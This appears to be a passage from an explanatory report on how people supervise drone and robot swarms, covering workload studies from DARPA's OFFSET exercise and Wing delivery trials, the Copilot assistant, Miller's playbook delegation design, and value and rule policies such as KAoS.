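On 16 November, official visitors watched the first 35 minutes, and the team wanted as many vehicles moving as possible. The other supervisor was on duty and launched the plan at 10:00. The vehicles blocked one another over the launch area. A supervisor would normally have given them time to resolve this themselves, but with visitors watching, this one began issuing new tactics early. During those 35 minutes, 16 per cent of the estimates showed overload. Overload peaked at 10:07, when the supervisor was trying to work out which vehicles were still blocked and whether the ones coming back had finished their tasks or been disabled. The day's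 longest spell of overload began at 10:43, after most of the visitors had left, and lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds. The supervisor was then trying to work out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries. Both times, the supervisor had to work out the state of a whole fleet, as the coordinator did for a single stopped drone.

The longest spell of overload in the exercise lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds and came the next day, when hardly anything was flying. High winds had made the team cautious, and the radio network kept failing. Each time the network restarted, the team also had to restart every vehicle and the software that assigned tasks. The supervisor was overloaded while trying to issue tactics as the team restarted the system with 30 simulated vehicles. Half an hour later, with the system working, the same supervisor had more than 100 simulated vehicles on tasks,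 and the workload estimates mostly stayed in the normal range.

The supervisors' accounts fit this pattern. One reported feeling "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose vehicles. It would assign real and simulated aircraft to the same tactic, so in one shift this supervisor had to select only simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew standing among the real aircraft. On another occasion, when position reports arrived at least half a minute late, the supervisor said, "We were flying blind." Both supervisors also found it disruptive when colleagues spoke to them. One described having to turn their attention away from the virtual display, work out what the colleague wanted, and then become absorbed in the display again.

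Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!" The exercise supports that answer for issuing commands, but the answer needs qualifying. On 16 November, the supervisor deployed 74 different real vehicles while the visitors watched, and 103 different vehicles once the team had added simulated ones. Those totals count all the vehicles used over a period. The number active at once fell steeply as the markers disabled them.

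One person gave the commands, but many others shared the work. Safety spotters watched the field, technicians changed batteries, and someone walked through the launch area reviving disabled aircraft with a Bluetooth device. Another team member shared in the decisions by telling the supervisor which plans and tactics to issue. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which split the human work into five roles. Its commander followed the mission on the software but did not directly command the swarm. An operator turned the plan into tactics, and a "health engineer" watched the network and the condition of individual vehicles. The other roles were a field operations officer and support staff. When the work is divided this way, the person issuing tactics does not also have to find out why a vehicle has stopped responding.

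### Delivery pilots with little to do

A delivery service has the opposite problem, because its aircraft seldom need human help. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) tested pilots from the drone-delivery company Wing on the company's own simulator. Software assigned the orders and flew the deliveries. The pilot watched for crewed aircraft and bad weather, and decided whether to pause the service, which kept more aircraft from taking off. Wing's pilots can also order an aircraft to land immediately, but they rarely do, and the researchers left that option out.

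Seven pilots took part, but the researchers discarded the data from one whose simulator had the wrong settings. The pilots had supervised unmanned aircraft for just over three years on average. Each worked for two hours in total. The first hour had an average of 27 or 31 aircraft in flight, depending on the group, and the second had an average of 76, with a peak of 96. Both hours followed the same order: a normal period, one crewed aircraft approaching, a second normal period, two crewed aircraft approaching, a third normal period, and then bad weather.

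Average workload was between 28.5 and 29.4 out of 100 in all conditions, as estimated with an updated version of the OFFSET method that also measured eye movements. Estimated workload never reached overload and sometimes fell below 20, the threshold for underload. Pilots rated their own workload lower than these estimates, and lowest in the busy hour. They answered 93 per cent of the situation awareness questions correctly in the first hour and 96 per cent in the second.

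The researchers had also predicted workload with a formula in which each additional aircraft adds less than the one before, because the eye can scan a group efficiently:

w = a(1 + r ln n)

Here *a* is the workload of monitoring one aircraft, *n* is the number in flight, and *r* is the rate of growth, which they set at 0.5. Going from 29 to 76 aircraft raises the calculated workload by 18 per cent. If every aircraft added the same amount, workload would be 2.6 times as high. The measured workload hardly changed. The full model, which also included the unexpected events, predicted average workloads of 78 and 92, both well into overload, but the sensors measured about 29.

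These results show that 76 aircraft working normally need not be harder to monitor than 30. Adams and colleagues go further, writing that the results "debunk" the theory that more aircraft make a pilot perform worse. But all six pilots had the busy hour second, after an hour of practice, so learning may have hidden some of the effect of the extra aircraft. Six pilots are also too few to rule out a modest effect. And the pilots did not have to direct aircraft individually or recover one that had failed, the work that overloaded the OFFSET supervisors.

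The high awareness scores also hide a serious lapse. Two of the three recurring questions were about whether the pilot expected to change the system's status in the next few minutes, and for most of the hour the right answer was no. Only the bad weather called for action. About 52 minutes into the hour, a line of text on the weather display changed, and the pilots should have paused the service. In the first session, four of the six answered wrongly more than two minutes later because they had not yet paused it, and three were still wrong more than five minutes after the change. The researchers think these pilots had probably not noticed the change, although most had been told roughly when to expect an update.

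Underload is a possible explanation. A supervisor with too little to do may look at the displays less often and lose track of what each vehicle is doing. If the coordinator's drones search without trouble for 50 minutes and then the dyke breaks, she has to work out again what is happening across the whole district when she has the least time. In the first Wing session, average workload fell from one normal period to the next. Among the pilots with 31 aircraft, it went from 34 to 28 to 25, just before the weather changed.

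The timing suggests a link, but the experiment doesn't prove one. In the second session, workload also dipped briefly into underload towards the end, yet the pilots did much better, presumably because they now knew that the weather might change. The display may have been partly to blame, because the researchers had replaced Wing's usual weather tools with a page of text that received only 3 per cent of all the pilots' glances. A clear alarm might have helped more than keeping the pilots busier. The researchers planned a second phase to vary other factors that might make the job harder, such as the size of the area, the density of aircraft and the variety of terrain.

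### When a software assistant adds work

Software that helps the supervisor can relieve one demand and create another. DARPA's Subterranean Challenge was a contest in which robots searched tunnels, urban underground spaces and caves, and only one person per team could direct them. A team led from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory built Copilot, a software assistant for that person. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes how Copilot developed.

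Before Copilot, a member of the pit crew read out paper checklists and told the supervisor what to do next. Then DARPA cut the number of people allowed in the staging area from ten to five, including the supervisor. The first version of Copilot replaced the checklists. It planned the tasks, put them in order and showed the supervisor the next four. The supervisor no longer had to remember the sequence, but still had to start most tasks, do parts of them by hand and confirm whether each had succeeded.

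The team had tested this version only in realistic cave simulations or with one real robot, and it did not scale well when they connected it to several. The number of tasks grew in proportion to the number of robots. The real robots also had loose cables and sensors that failed to start, so tasks fell behind and the supervisor had to work on them out of order, which made the list hard to use. Kaufmann and colleagues report about 60 tasks for setting up and deploying four robots. The contest allowed 30 minutes for setup, which works out to one task every 30 seconds, or one every 20 seconds with six robots. A supervisor who had to start and confirm each task would have little time for anything else.

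The team therefore rebuilt Copilot "to reduce and not just shift workload". The new version generates the tasks for whichever robots the supervisor selects and carries out many of them itself. It checks that the conditions are right before each task and that the task has worked afterwards. If a task fails, it retries several times before reporting the failure. It updates the schedule about every second and a half, and if delays make the plan impossible, it relaxes some deadlines. The supervisor still makes some decisions, such as whether to send a robot into the cave. The redesigned display puts each robot's tasks beside its condition, because the supervisor had been losing time switching between applications.

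Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that the new system reduced this kind of overhead and left more time for exploring. They compared the final with an earlier round of the contest, but between the two rounds the crew size changed and they redesigned both the display and the assistant. The comparison therefore supports the changes together but can't show how much of the benefit came from Copilot. The supervisor still has to deal with failures that Copilot cannot fix, and a fault in something the robots share, such as the radio network, can cause several at once.

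Another team in the same contest took the opposite approach and planned for very little human involvement, according to *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021). In the team's first field deployment, the supervisor saw that robots sometimes reported the wrong type or location of objects they found, which showed the value of letting a person step in. The team gave the supervisor more control, but the workload rose "substantially" as the fleet grew. The designers say that some seemingly small improvements to the interface, which made the controls quicker to use, then cut the workload drastically.

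### Estimating workload as it happens

An assistant that could detect when the supervisor was overloaded could hold back unimportant alerts or take over some tasks, then hand the tasks back when things were quiet. Adams and colleagues report that the method used in OFFSET had already done something similar in a laboratory. People carried out four tasks based on supervising a single remotely piloted aircraft while software used live estimates of their workload to adjust how much the automation did, and overall performance improved.

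The estimates were more accurate in the laboratory because the researchers knew what each person was doing from moment to moment. They did not have that information at Fort Campbell. They also could not measure visual workload there, because the headset could not be combined with an eye tracker. Instead they used a fixed average from a model of a person supervising one large aircraft, made with IMPRINT Pro, a program that models how demanding each task is. The estimate therefore did not rise when the display became crowded, although one supervisor considered visual demands the largest part of the workload. The fixed value also raised the low scores, which weakens the finding that the supervisors were never underloaded. The noise meter failed repeatedly too. In the shifts where it worked at all, it captured only about a fifth of the readings, and the researchers filled in the rest with random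 values based on the good ones.

Researchers can't calculate an ordinary error rate for such estimates, because there is no true workload score to check them against. The closest check is the supervisors' own ratings. Every ten minutes or so, the supervisors rated each component of their workload from 1 to 7, and the researchers converted the ratings to a 100-point scale. In the three shifts that Adams and colleagues examine most closely, the estimates and the ratings differed by an average of 8, 10 and 16 points. Some difference is expected, since the ratings are coarse and use the supervisors' own weights for the components. But the average estimate was only about 13 points below the overload threshold, so a difference of this size can change whether a moment counts as overload.

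The software's workload estimates and the supervisor's own ratings both had weaknesses. At 10:43 on 16 November, as the longest estimated overload of that shift began, the supervisor gave one of the lowest workload ratings of the day. Part of the high estimate came from the physical component, which the software calculated from heart rate, breathing and posture. The supervisor was not moving enough to explain it, and Adams and colleagues suspect stress and fatigue. If they are right, software that reassigned tasks according to this estimate would have been responding partly to stress and fatigue rather than to workload. The supervisor's ratings were also incomplete. At 12:40 the next day, when the estimated workload was high, the experimenter missed a rating because of a distraction.

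## How does a playbook work?

The supervisors at Fort Campbell were often overloaded when they had to choose vehicles by hand or work out what each one was doing. With a playbook, the supervisor names a team task, and software picks the vehicles, plans their routes and tracks their progress. Much of the design comes from Christopher Miller, a researcher at Smart Information Flow Technologies, who modelled it on how people delegate work.

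### What supervisor and subordinate owe each other

Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes what delegation requires of a supervisor and her subordinates. The supervisor keeps the authority that goes with her responsibility for the result. She has to know what her subordinates can and can't do, and if she doubts they can manage a task, she should give more detailed instructions and watch them more carefully. The subordinates have to know the work well, because the more they know, the more she can delegate.

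Delegating also sets limits within which subordinates may decide for themselves. The supervisor can require them to check with her before they use certain resources, but she saves work only if she gives up some decisions. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, describes this as a contract: "perform within the space I have delegated to you and I won't blame you." Under such a contract, the supervisor is responsible for a badly expressed order. If the coordinator in the flooded district marks the wrong bank of the river, the drones have done their part if they search it thoroughly. Miller adds that it would help if a subordinate noticed the mistake, but he doesn't require subordinates to look for it.

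The two sides also need a shared language. Miller wants one that is easy to use, works whether the supervisor has an hour or a few seconds, and lets her refer directly to tasks, goals and limits. Above all, its words have to mean the same thing to both sides. Suppose the coordinator says "search" and means checking every upper window, while the software treats a street as searched after one pass overhead. She would see the street marked as finished and send the boat elsewhere, although nobody had checked the windows.

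### Five kinds of instruction

Miller distinguishes five kinds of instruction, each of which gives the subordinate a different duty. The table shows one order, to search the flooded school, in all five forms.

| Instruction | The coordinator's order | The drones' duty |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "By noon, I want to know about everyone stranded at the school." | Achieve the goal by any available means, or report that they can't |
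| Plan | "Fly to the school, photograph the roof and then each upper window, and come back." | Follow the steps if possible, whatever the outcome, or report that they can't |
| Thing to avoid | "While you search the school, keep away from the hospital's helicopter pad." | Avoid it if possible, or report that they can't |
| Stipulation | "Use the drone with the thermal camera for the school." | Do what it requires if possible, or report that they can't |
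| Policy | "Searching the school is worth 10 points, the care home 8 and any other building 1." | Make the choices that gain the most value |

If smoke covered the school, drones given the goal of seeing the roof would have to find another way to do it, perhaps by flying lower or returning when the smoke cleared. If they had only the plan, they could do exactly what the coordinator asked and come back with photographs of smoke.

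Unlike the others, a policy has no obvious point of failure. The drones can always make the best choice available, even if that choice leaves the school unsearched, so the coordinator can't rely on a failure report to find out.

A supervisor can combine these instructions, for example by ordering the plan, requiring the thermal camera and putting the helicopter pad out of bounds. Miller's playbook prototypes supported only plans and stipulations. He thought a fairly small change to the interface and the planner could let them handle things to avoid. Supporting goals would require changing the task model, which listed actions but did not separately record each one's purpose. He built policies into a different system.

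### The shared task model

The shared language is a task model, a structured description of the tasks that the vehicles can perform. Miller and colleagues describe the vehicles' tasks because these are what the supervisor will order, whereas a conventional task analysis describes what the person does.

The model is a hierarchy. At the top is a broad task, and each level below breaks the one above into smaller tasks. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, gives the example of "Overfly target", in which an aircraft flies near a chosen place and photographs it. The aircraft has to get airborne, fly to the target, take the picture and withdraw. Flying to the target consists of one or more flights between waypoints. A play for searching part of the flooded district might look like this:

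- Get airborne, either by launching a drone or by taking over one that is already flying.
- Gather at a meeting point (optional).
- Fly to the area through as many waypoints as the route needs.
- Search each street, with either one pass or two passes from opposite directions.
- If the camera picks out a possible person, photograph them and alert the coordinator.
- Return and land.

The list shows the relationships that a task model has to record. Some tasks have a fixed order, because a drone has to reach a street before searching it. Gathering is optional, but if the drones do it, they do it before they set off for the area. The two ways of searching are alternatives, and the planner has to pick one. The alert is conditional, since the drone sends it only if it sees something.

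Miller and colleagues built the same relationships into their model for unmanned combat aircraft. A ground attack had to include an approach, an attack and a withdrawal. It could also include an attempt to suppress the enemy's air defences. The model contained three methods for doing this, including a decoy and artillery support.

The name of a play therefore stands for a goal and a limited range of ways to reach it. Miller's 2014 paper gives the example of the "Hail Mary" pass from American football, in which several players run far up the field and the quarterback throws to one of them. The players can run many different patterns and still be performing the play. A running play might gain just as much ground, but it wouldn't be a Hail Mary. These limits help the supervisor predict what her team will do. The coordinator knows that the drones will fly over streets and then come home, even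 though she doesn't know which drone will take which street.

The model also has to stop dividing tasks at some level. Miller and colleagues set one lowest level for the supervisor and another for the software. The lowest task that the supervisor needs to command might be "move to this position". To carry it out, the software may have to reason about much finer tasks, which on a larger aircraft include setting the wing flaps and adjusting the fuel supply. The supervisor has no reason to see these finer tasks.

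For the same reason, she almost never completes a plan herself. Miller and colleagues imagine a commander who orders a flap setting of 3.17 degrees at 13:42:27.16. Nobody can know that this setting will be right until a fraction of a second before it is needed, so the order would be out of date long before take-off. In practice, the only fully specified plans are records of completed missions.

The supervisor works with a partial plan, choosing some tasks, filling in some details and leaving the rest open. The plan can be executed once it contains enough for the software to fill in the rest. How much is enough depends on the software and on any choices the designer reserves for a person. Miller and colleagues often required a person to name the target even when the planner could have chosen one.

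### From the screen to the vehicle

Four pieces of software connect the supervisor to the vehicles: the interface, the planner, a component that adjusts the plan in flight, and the vehicles' own controls. The interface and the planner use the task model. Miller's group and Honeywell Laboratories built a prototype interface for planning combat missions before take-off. The upper half of the screen showed the plan as a diagram of tasks. Below it were a map and separate panels for the available aircraft and those already chosen.

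The user picked tasks from menus and places from the map. Before each click on the map, the software had already recorded which detail the click would fill in, such as the rendezvous point, so the user didn't have to type coordinates or explain them. Miller and colleagues included the map because the task diagram clearly showed which tasks had to come before others, but not where they would happen or which aircraft would be involved. A timeline showed what each aircraft would be doing and when.

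The planner, which Miller calls the Mission Analysis Component, works out the missing parts. It breaks the broad task into smaller ones and keeps breaking those down until the next component can carry them out. Computer scientists call this hierarchical task network planning. At each step, the planner also checks limits such as fuel, deadlines and the number of aircraft. Each choice can rule out others. If the coordinator assigns a drone to the school for the next 20 minutes, for example, the planner removes it from every other task during that time.

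The user can ask the planner to check a plan that she is building or to finish it for her. As she builds, the planner can grey out impossible menu options. If she asks it to finish, it chooses the completion that makes the best use of resources and displays the result. She can then undo some of her choices and try again. The planner either keeps to everything she has specified or explains why it can't produce a plan. It can call on separate programs for specialised work, such as finding an efficient route.

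An event-handling component then takes over the plan and continually adjusts it as the vehicles carry it out. It sends instructions to the vehicles' own control software, which flies or drives them. *HDRC3* describes a software architecture for unmanned aircraft in which this lowest layer's functions include take-off, landing, flight to waypoints and, for helicopters and similar aircraft, hovering.

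Miller and colleagues label the planner's output "provably correct plans" and the event handler's "provably safe reactions" in their diagram of the system. These guarantees can only be as good as the information behind them. In the text, they promise a plan that is feasible within the planner's "constraint knowledge". If a power line is missing from the flood map, the planner may draw a route through the line and still classify the plan as feasible.

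### One search from call to landing

The coordinator now wants to search 12 streets around the school. She has five drones at a sports ground, four minutes' flight away. Four are ordinary models with 30 minutes of battery, including a required five-minute reserve. The fifth has a heavy thermal camera and can safely fly for only 20 minutes. One pass over a street takes four minutes.

She calls the search play and specifies only the area on the map and the sports ground as the place to take off and land. An ordinary drone has 25 usable minutes. Flying out and back takes eight, which leaves 17 for searching, enough for four streets. The planner therefore assigns four streets to each of three ordinary drones, with a flight time of 24 minutes each. It draws the lanes, sets different heights where routes cross, and leaves out the optional meeting point because the drones don't need to arrive together.

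The menu also offers two-pass searches, but the planner has greyed out that option. At eight minutes a street, one battery would let each ordinary drone search only two streets and the thermal drone only one, so all five together would finish nine of the 12.

The coordinator then remembers that one of the streets contains the care home, where some residents may be in bed and out of an ordinary camera's sight. She stipulates that the thermal drone must search that street, and the planner revises the rest of the plan to fit. It assigns the thermal drone that street and two neighbouring ones, which is all its battery allows. Two ordinary drones can search eight more. That makes 11, so the planner adds a fourth drone for the last street.

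She could also choose every drone, route and height herself and have the planner check her work, or she could stop after the first two details. In Miller's combat prototype, the user had to name a play and four places: the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. A person could produce a workable plan for several aircraft with "as few as five selections", presumably the play and those four places. Miller thought a better planner could reduce the number further.

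Now suppose she moves the search to a village 16 minutes downstream. A drone would need 32 minutes to fly there and back, but a full battery lasts only 30. The planner can't complete the play, and it has to report this to her. Miller's prototype did this when a user chose targets too far for the aircraft's fuel. The coordinator could then pick a closer launch site or send the boat.

An ordinary drone could fly to a hamlet 12 minutes away, search one street and return in 28 minutes, but it would land with two minutes of battery left instead of the five kept in reserve. Miller's 2014 paper recommends that the software warn the supervising pilot before it starts any play that would take an aircraft down to its minimum fuel. The coordinator might accept the risk if someone in the hamlet had called for help.

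Plans can also fail during flight. If one drone's battery drains too quickly, the event handler can send it home before it reaches its last street. The drone with only one street to search has time to search that one too. If no drone could, the coordinator would need to be told that the street was still unsearched. Miller intended the planner to keep checking for problems such as equipment failures and headwinds, but *Delegation Architectures* was still describing what a real-time system would have to do.

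Because the plan states what should happen, the software can also select what to report. Miller compares this to an anaesthetist supervising several junior colleagues. The anaesthetist reviews their plans at the start and gets brief updates, but they interrupt her if something departs significantly from what she expects. The coordinator could likewise ignore three drones that are on schedule and hear at once about the one that has turned back. This would make it easier to work out what the team is doing, but only if the software can distinguish important departures from trivial ones.

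### How much one call covers

A call can vary mainly in how abstract it is, meaning how high it sits in the hierarchy of tasks, and in how many vehicles or other resources it covers, which Miller calls its level of aggregation.

An order's level of detail and the number of vehicles it addresses can vary separately. "Drone 3, fly to this point" is a detailed order to one vehicle, and "All drones, climb to 60 metres" is an equally detailed order to the whole team. "Drone 3, search the school" leaves one drone to plan several tasks, while "Search the district" leaves the whole team to do so. An abstract order to many vehicles saves the coordinator the most work, but she gives up the most control over how they carry it out.

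The time available usually determines how much detail a supervisor can give. Miller and colleagues compare calling a play in flight to calling one on a basketball court, where the captain has time for little more than the play's name. During a time-out, the team can discuss changes, and between games it can develop new plays. A pilot who tells an unmanned wingman to "reconnoitre" an area gives a complex order in a moment, but leaves the aircraft to choose its own path and speed.

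Rank may matter too. A senior commander with many aircraft might give orders only at the highest levels, while a more junior one might want to review every step.

The supervisor also has to decide how much authority to give the automation when she calls a play. Miller suggests seven degrees of authority in place of the ten-level scale of automation. They range from full authority, where the automation doesn't have to report what it has done, to none. In between, she can override the automation or must approve its actions, much as on the older scale. At one level, the automation only watches what she does and points out problems.

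The software can have different levels of authority over different parts of the same play. The coordinator might let the drones choose their own routes but require her approval before one drops a life jacket. Miller's military example is the rule that a person must approve any release of weapons. Authority over resources can vary too, so the software might use the coordinator's own drones freely but need permission to borrow one from the next district.

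Until then, Miller's playbooks had handled authority in only one way. The software could make any plan that respected the supervisor's stipulations, and then submitted it for approval either before the vehicles started or while they were already carrying it out. Approval after the vehicles have started is a chance to override them. Overriding a search late may waste a few minutes of battery, but if a vehicle has already dropped a life jacket or used a weapon, it may be too late to undo the action.

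A supervisor must also be able to change her instructions. In *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Miller, Draper and colleagues (2013) set out to let pilots instruct, redirect and override vehicles as freely as they could well-trained people. In the flooded district, the coordinator should be able to pull one drone out of a search without cancelling the whole play.

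It is also difficult for the planner to account for what the vehicles are already doing. If the operator calls a search while two drones are circling nearby, those drones don't need to take off. Miller named this as one of the challenges in moving from planning on the ground to giving orders in flight.

### Swarm tactics as plays

The tactics that the OFFSET teams used at Fort Campbell apply the same idea to much larger groups. DARPA arranged the work in four levels. The mission is at the top, followed by tactics, which direct a group of vehicles, then "primitives", which direct a single vehicle, and then the algorithms that read its sensors and drive its motors.

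*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, which describes Northrop Grumman's system for OFFSET, cites playbooks as one of its inspirations. One example tactic is an overhead scan. The software divides an area into regions and sends vehicles to them with a primitive called "move-to", which uses algorithms to find the vehicle's position, plan a path and avoid obstacles. Another primitive monitors the vehicle's surroundings as it moves. If the vehicle meets a threat it can't avoid, a third primitive can interrupt the move and respond.

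A tactic can also contain other tactics. A "breach" of a building might combine constant surveillance with tactics for entering, exploring and securing it. The supervisor can link several tactics into a longer plan and change it as the situation develops. The Northrop Grumman team let supervisors draw their orders with simple gestures, as an officer sketches a plan on a paper map. The coordinator could circle the area around the school and have the software divide it among 50 drones. She would make the same gesture for five drones, so giving the order would hardly take more work with a larger team.

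A play in Miller's task model is a template that a separate planner fills in, whereas a Northrop Grumman tactic is a Python program that issues commands to the vehicles. The engineer who writes the tactic can use existing tools to share out the work, but has to decide in advance much of what Miller's planner would work out for each mission.

The team reports that in November 2021 one person controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. That person belonged to the five-role crew and did not have to deal with every failure alone. They could ask the health engineer to command a single vehicle or find out what had gone wrong with it.

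### What a playbook costs

Someone has to write the plays before a supervisor can call them, and how easy that is depends partly on the software. Miller's combat prototype had only three top-level plays. In principle, users could have created others by adapting existing plays or starting from scratch, but his group hadn't built that feature. Northrop Grumman made writing tactics easier for people who weren't robotics experts, and its engineers could test a new tactic in a simple simulation on an ordinary laptop. The tactic would then appear in the supervisor's interface. This is still desk work for an engineer, and the coordinator couldn't do it while the water was rising.

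The coordinator may face a situation that no play fits. Suppose several people are drifting downstream on a section of roof. Her search play covers a fixed area, but she needs two drones to follow the roof as it moves while a third looks for a place where the boat can reach it.

The hierarchy lets her drop to a lower level and direct each drone with smaller tasks, such as flying to a point or hovering. But she then has to coordinate the drones herself during an emergency, when she has the least attention to spare. She could also call the play closest to what she needs and keep correcting it, but that might take even longer if the software kept sending the drones back to the original area.

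More plays, or more options within each play, would cover more situations but give the supervisor more to learn and search through. Miller points out that instructions can't save time if they have to cover every possibility. A supervisor who had to foresee every situation and fault would be writing a program rather than delegating.

People fill the gaps in instructions with shared assumptions. A football captain doesn't have to tell his players not to shoot their opponents, even though shooting them might clear the way for a pass. Miller calls this background of rules and priorities the "backplane". Existing control systems have a little of it. Many unmanned aircraft return to a set point when they lose contact, and many systems warn of low fuel. Miller's group added play-calling on top of such default behaviour.

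These defaults can also surprise the supervisor. If the coordinator has sent a drone to hover over a stranded family and the radio link fails, its default may be to fly home. That is a sensible rule, but she might have wanted the drone to stay and mark the family's position. Miller warns that in any moderately complex system, the mix of explicit orders and unstated assumptions can produce unexpected results. A supervisor therefore has to learn the defaults as well as the plays.

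Miller notes that delegation may even cause more work than it saves, as anyone who has managed a badly trained subordinate will know. Neither his early papers nor those with his colleagues could show how often this would happen with a playbook, because the systems were at the proof-of-concept stage and no one had yet tested them rigorously with people. He also thought that supervisors would probably still need a more general kind of instruction to tell the vehicles what matters most when no play fits an unfamiliar situation.

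## How does control by policy work?

The coordinator can use a policy to prepare for events that no play in her library covers, such as people drifting downstream on a piece of roof. She uses a value policy to tell the drones beforehand what matters most, and a rule policy to tell them what they may, must or must not do.

### Why decide in advance?

A supervisor can order a plan only if she knows what she wants done. Miller describes two situations in which she doesn't. She may have no single goal, only a view of which outcomes would be better than others. Or she may have to give instructions long before the event, for circumstances nobody can foresee in detail. At six in the morning, the coordinator can't predict which streets will be flooded by noon, but she knows that a stranded person matters more than a damaged bridge.

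A policy also relieves the supervisor of decisions that come up too often for one person to make. If six drones each have something to send over a crowded radio network once a minute, someone or something has to rank a new request every ten seconds. The vehicles can also keep following a policy after they lose contact, as the CODE aircraft did with their commander's intent.

The word "policy" has another meaning in robotics, where it often refers to a complete mapping from states to actions, as Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues note in *A Semantically Rich Policy Based Approach to Robot Control*. In reinforcement learning, software learns such a mapping by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. A drone's learned policy would give it an action for every combination of position, battery level and wind. The plan that Thrun and colleagues found so hard to draw was a policy in this sense.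 A supervisor's policy specifies much less and leaves most choices to the vehicles. Her value policy is closer to the rewards in reinforcement learning, since it specifies what the software should aim for rather than what it should do.

### Sharing a battlefield network

Miller, Harry Funk and colleagues built a value policy system for dividing up battlefield bandwidth, the capacity of a communications network. Many units want to send and receive information at once, and the network can't carry it all. The designers couldn't fix a ranking themselves, because priorities differ between commanders and change with the situation. So each commander wrote a policy in advance, and the software used it to score requests as they arrived.

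A statement in the policy covers a region of possible requests, which the commander marks out with up to four properties:

- *Owner:* the person or task that wants the information.
- *Source:* where the information is now.
- *Destination:* the machine it should go to, which may not be the owner's.
- *Content:* what the information is about.

The commander then gives that region an importance. Miller's examples all lie between 0 and 1. One gives any request for weather information 0.2. Another gives 0.8 to weather requests from a particular reconnaissance task, if the information comes from a named satellite and goes to a named division. A separate diagram ends with a catch-all statement worth 0.1. Together they make a short policy:

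| Order | Owner | Source | Destination | Content | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zone Reconnaissance task | Satellite 476B | 3rd Air Cavalry Division | Weather | 0.8 |
| 2 | Any | Any | Any | Weather | 0.2 |
| 3 | Any | Any | Any | Any | 0.1 |

The software reads down the list and stops at the first statement that fits. A request from the reconnaissance task that meets all the conditions in line 1 gets 0.8. If the same task requests weather from a different satellite, the request doesn't match line 1 and gets 0.2. A supply convoy's request for a map gets 0.1. The order matters because the regions overlap. If lines 1 and 2 changed places, the general statement would apply to every weather request, and the reconnaissance task would never get more than 0.2. Commanders therefore usually put the most specific statements first.

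A resource controller, another piece of software, uses these values to decide which requests get bandwidth and with what priority. It can also grant part of a request. In a more refined version, the person making the request describes how fresh, accurate or detailed the information should be. The request's importance then sets the maximum score the controller can get for fulfilling it, and poorer information scores lower.

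Suppose the drones' network in the flooded district can carry ten units of data. A request for video of a rooftop has an importance of 0.8 and needs all ten units, while a request for a new map of the water's edge has an importance of 0.5 and needs five. If the controller had to satisfy each request fully or not at all, it would send only the video, for a total value of 0.8. But if coarser video needs only five units and has a value of 0.6, the controller can send both, for a total of 1.1. Sending both is better only if the coordinator can still tell a person from a chimney in the coarser video; otherwise, 0.6 is too high a value for it.

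Commanders can also group statements into sets and switch between them as circumstances change. The coordinator might have one set for rising water and another for falling water.

### When commanders disagree

A commander's policy has to fit with their superiors' policies. In Miller's system, the software matches a request first against the policy of the commander responsible for it, then against that of the commander's superior, and so on up the chain. Each match produces a value, and each superior chooses how to combine the value from their own policy with the one from the level below.

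Suppose the coordinator's policy gives 0.7 to video of the school, and the regional commander's gives it 0.5. The result depends on the regional commander's choice:

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (0.7 + 0.5) ÷ 2 | 0.6 |
| Ceiling | The lower of 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Floor | The higher of 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Weighted average, with the superior counting three times as much | (0.7 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ 4 | 0.55 |

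A ceiling stops the coordinator from rating her own requests above the value the region gives them, though she can still rate them lower. A floor guarantees a request a minimum value even if she rates it lower.

A superior can also replace the subordinate's value outright. In Miller's diagram, a request passes through three levels of command. The lowest commander gives it 0.9, the next one replaces that with 0.5, and the top commander averages the 0.5 with 0.7 to get 0.6. The lowest commander's value has no effect on the result. A supervisor who relies on her own policy therefore needs to see the final value as well as the one she wrote.

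The same method can work without a chain of command. Miller and colleagues used it in a system for airline dispatchers, who reorganise flights after a disruption. They represented the interests of crew scheduling, maintenance, marketing, finance and passengers, each with its own weight.

Many planners for unmanned vehicles already contain something like a value policy, although the supervisor didn't write it. It is the objective function, the formula the software uses to score possible plans and pick the best one. Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, point out that such a formula typically counts only the variables that designers chose at the start, with fixed weights. If the formula rewards short flights, the coordinator can't tell the planner that she would accept longer ones today to reach the care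 home sooner. Clare and colleagues proposed letting supervisors change the formula.

How well control by policy works also depends on how the software displays its scores. NASA researchers built a planner that let pilots change the weights of different factors to match their own priorities. The pilots found the numerical output misleading, so the researchers replaced it with descriptions in plain English. A plan that scores 0.62 can look better than one that scores 0.58, even when the difference comes from weights that somebody guessed.

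### Permissions and obligations

Values allow trade-offs, but some limits should hold whatever the possible gain. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) developed KAoS, software for writing rules and enforcing them on robots and other computer systems. A KAoS policy is an enforceable constraint on what an actor does in a given situation. Johnson and colleagues describe two types, authorisations and obligations, each of which can be positive or negative:

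| Type of rule | Effect | Example in the flooded district |
|---|---|---|
| Positive authorisation | Permits an action | Drones may fly over the school. |
| Negative authorisation | Forbids an action | Drones may not fly over the hospital's helicopter pad. |
| Positive obligation | Requires an action | A drone that finds a person must alert the coordinator. |
| Negative obligation | Waives a requirement | A drone need not send an alert about a person already in the boat. |

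In KAoS, the supervisor can write a rule that all robots must give a warning before they move. The rule also applies to any robot that joins the team later, and each robot can warn in its own way, by beeping or by flashing its lights. An engineer could instead program one robot to beep before it moves, perhaps with a switch to turn the beep off, but that code would cover only that robot and that kind of warning.

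KAoS can apply such general rules because it contains an ontology, a formal vocabulary of actors, actions and the relationships between them. The ontology records the classes of robot and what each can do. The supervisor doesn't have to learn this formal language, because she writes the rules through a graphical interface.

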